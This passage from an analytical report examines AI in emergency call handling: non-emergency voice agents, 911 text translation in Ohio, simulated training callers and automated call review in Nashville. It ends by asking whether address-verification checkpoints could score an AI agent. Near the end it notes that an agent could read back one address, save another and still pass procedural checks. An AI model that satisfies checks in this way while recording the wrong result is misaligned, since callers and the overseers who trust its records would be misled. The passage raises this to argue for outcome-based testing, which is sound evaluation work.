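None of these centres seems to have published results by accent, or figures for how often its agent takes down a wrong address, repeats a question or fails to transfer an emergency. OPCD reports that its compliance team has heavily audited the New Orleans agent, but gives no figures from the audits. For Lake County, the only public data is a call count.

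The meaning of Volusia's 98.5% depends on what officials count as resolved. If a report is resolved whenever the call ends without a transfer, the figure includes callers who gave up and reports with the wrong house number. SECOMM's *Aurelian Call Assistant*, from a centre in Washington State, gives a much lower figure, about 74%, for the non-emergency calls that similar agencies handle through automation, but the two percentages probably measure different things.

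The most important missing number is the share of emergencies that an agent fails to pass on. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of the 600,000 calls a non-emergency line received each year were emergencies, an agent that transferred 99% of those emergencies would still miss 60 a year. A published total of 600,000 calls would not show them.

Nobody outside the centres can compare the agents' error rates with those of the call-takers they relieve, because both are mostly unpublished. Centres may have better data than they publish, and the lack of published error rates is not evidence that the agents make many errors.

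### Transcribing and analysing calls

Baldock reports that the British police reforms include AI that will transcribe 999 and 101 calls, but gives no error rates. A human call-taker will still listen to the caller, so a transcription error need not send anyone to the wrong street. If the transcript disagrees with the call-taker's notes, the difference could prompt a useful check. However, speech recognisers often get street names wrong, and a busy call-taker might copy a wrong name from the screen.

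AI can also analyse calls without the caller or the public knowing. Seattle's fire department used it on medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Callers in New Orleans get no explicit warning that they are speaking to an AI system, although GovTech describes the voice as obviously not human. If people initiate repair less often with an artificial agent, telling callers that they are speaking to one could make them less likely to correct it. That would be a reason to add more checks rather than to hide that the system is an AI.

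### Translating texts to 911

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, give the most detailed outside account of a system in use. They examined translation software that lets people in an Ohio city of 900,000 text 911 in 55 languages. Court and Elsner are researchers at Ohio State University, and Downing is a social worker who leads a team helping immigrant and refugee victims of crime.

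The centre introduced texting in 2019 for people who are deaf or can't safely speak, and its dispatchers still ask anyone who texts to call if they can. It provides human interpreters for voice calls and used them on about 4,000 of 670,000 calls (0.6%) in 2024, although an estimated 6.4% of residents over the age of five speak English less than "very well".

Court and Downing visited at the end of September 2025 with two of Downing's colleagues, who speak Arabic and Nepali. The colleagues had prepared phrases from real text messages to see how the software handled dialect, typing mistakes, idioms, ambiguous references and switches between languages. Three of the centre's staff and a representative of the software company met them.

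Both colleagues had trouble using the service:

- **Arabic.** The software supports only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use in texts. Dialect words and spellings caused clear difficulties.
- **Nepali.** The software recognises only the Devanagari script. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed.

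Messages in non-Latin scripts get through only on AT&T's phone network. The service was advertised as letting residents text 911 in their native language, but some of the county's most common languages are not among the 55.

The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data and no quality checks. Its representative said the aim was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether that happened. No human translator reviewed the messages during or after an exchange.

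The display also makes repair harder. The dispatcher sees the original message and the English translation, while the person texting sees neither the translation nor the detected language. The service doesn't disclose that a machine is translating. Suppose someone texts that the fire is next door, but the translation puts it in the sender's own house. The sender can correct the error only if the dispatcher's reply reveals it, as "Is everyone out of your house?" would.

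Court and colleagues recommend showing both the texter and the dispatcher the translation and the detected language. Someone texting in Nepali is more likely to know enough English to notice a mistake than a dispatcher is to know Nepali. Showing the translation would work like a read-back, without taking up a turn. Court and colleagues accept that long warnings could slow down or confuse a person in danger, and want researchers to test this.

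The visit covered two languages and produced no error rate. The service was new and had handled too few messages for a statistical analysis, and neither the centre nor the supplier had invited one. But a single visit was enough to find that the software did not support the way many local people write. The supplier or the centre could have discovered this before launch by asking local people.

Whether the service is still worth using depends on what else the caller can use. Court and colleagues object that people often compare machine translation with no help at all, when US law requires emergency services to provide language access and this centre already has interpreters. A call with an interpreter is probably the better choice for someone who can speak safely, but a flawed translation may be the only one available to someone hiding from an attacker.

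### Training call-takers in Nashville

Nashville's emergency centre trains call-takers with simulated calls in which a language model plays the caller. Chen and Ma (2026) report in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* that the system had 190 users and 1,120 training sessions in six months. A trainer chooses the incident and the type of caller, and the call takes place over an ordinary telephone set-up. The 100 caller profiles vary in age, emotional state, command of English and vulnerabilities such as cognitive impairment.

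The researchers first concentrated on adding more kinds of incident. Testing a prototype with the centre's staff showed that the variety of callers mattered more, because a calm native speaker and a panicked second-language speaker reporting the same heart attack require different skills. One training coordinator doubted that AI could simulate distress until hearing it play a panicked caller who didn't speak English.

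After each session, software reviews the trainee's performance and staff check its report. In one case, a trainee complained that the software had given no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling, asking about cross-streets or checking a map. Under stress, the trainee had confused asking for the address with verifying it. Staff reviewed such complaints and found that 28% were due to trainees' own mistakes.

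Chen and Ma have not yet measured whether practice with simulated callers improves performance on live calls. The system has no access to live calls, which limits the harm it can do, but it could still teach trainees to handle frightened callers as a language model portrays them, which may not match how real callers behave.

The same centre also uses AI to review real calls. Its staff could check only about 3% of calls by hand, at an average of 11.5 minutes each. Chen, An and colleagues (2025), in *LogiDebrief*, report that their software has helped to review 1,701 real calls and saved 311.85 hours. That total is exactly 11 minutes per call, so it looks like a fixed estimate multiplied by the number of calls rather than a measurement of the time saved.

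The software first works out which services the call needs, what kind of incident it is and whether anyone's life is in danger. It then selects the rules that apply and asks a language model narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address. It uses formal logic to combine the answers with conditions and time limits. For an animal bite, for example, the call-taker should advise raising the bitten limb, unless the animal was a snake. When the researchers instead asked Llama 3.2 to judge a whole call at once, its success rate fell from about 78% to 42% as the prompts got longer.

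On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best method that used only a language model. If this method's rate applies to individual checks, a form with 20 checks would contain about one mistake.

### Could the same checkpoints score an AI agent?

*PACE* (Chen, Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes a system for choosing each trainee's next exercises. According to the paper, the centre's manual contains 857 checkpoints. (The review software splits the centre's rules more finely, into 2,215 requirements.) For each checkpoint that comes up in a practice call, a language model records whether the trainee complied, complied partly or violated the rule, or whether the rule did not apply. The model also classifies errors as slips, omissions or misconceptions, and notes whether the caller prompted the action.

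That last detail is useful for studying repair because it distinguishes call-takers who reliably read back an address unasked from those who do so only when the caller asks, "Did you get the number?" The system treats a prompted success as weaker evidence of skill.

The review software's rules for addresses cover much of what skilled call-takers do. The examples and the last column are additions.

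| Rule | On Alder Street | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call-taker asks for the address early | "What's the address?" | The call-taker mishears the answer |
| The caller gives a valid address | "Fifteen Alder Street" | The fire is next door |
| The call-taker verifies it with nearby geography | "Fifteen, across from the school?" | The caller says "yes" without listening |
| The call-taker verifies it again before the call ends | "So that's fifteen Alder Street?" | The saved record has a different number |

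A centre could apply these rules to an AI agent with little change. The agent would take the trainee's place on the phone, and the simulated callers already include people with limited English. The scores would show whether the agent verifies addresses unprompted and skips the second check when a caller is upset. No one seems to have published a study of this.

The checkpoints would not be enough, because they mainly record whether a check took place. An agent could read back "fifteen", save "fifty" and pass all four rules. The third rule compares the address the call-taker says with the one the caller says, but it relies on the transcript. If the recogniser transcribes the caller's "fifteen" as "fifty" and the agent reads back "fifty", the two addresses match despite the error.

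These rules also do not penalise unnecessary questions, so an agent that verified the address six times would do as well as one that verified it twice. Applied literally, the first rule could mark down an agent for not asking for an address the caller had already given. A list can cover only ambiguities that someone anticipated, which might not include "the house next door at fifteen Alder Street".

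A fuller test would check the outcome as well as the procedure. In a simulated call, the trainers can set the true address in advance and compare it with the one the agent saved. They could also count repeated questions, time the checks and run the same scenario with real speakers of different accents. For reports that an agent has already taken from the public, the centre could compare the saved address with the place where officers found the problem, and publish the number of wrong addresses alongside the number of calls.
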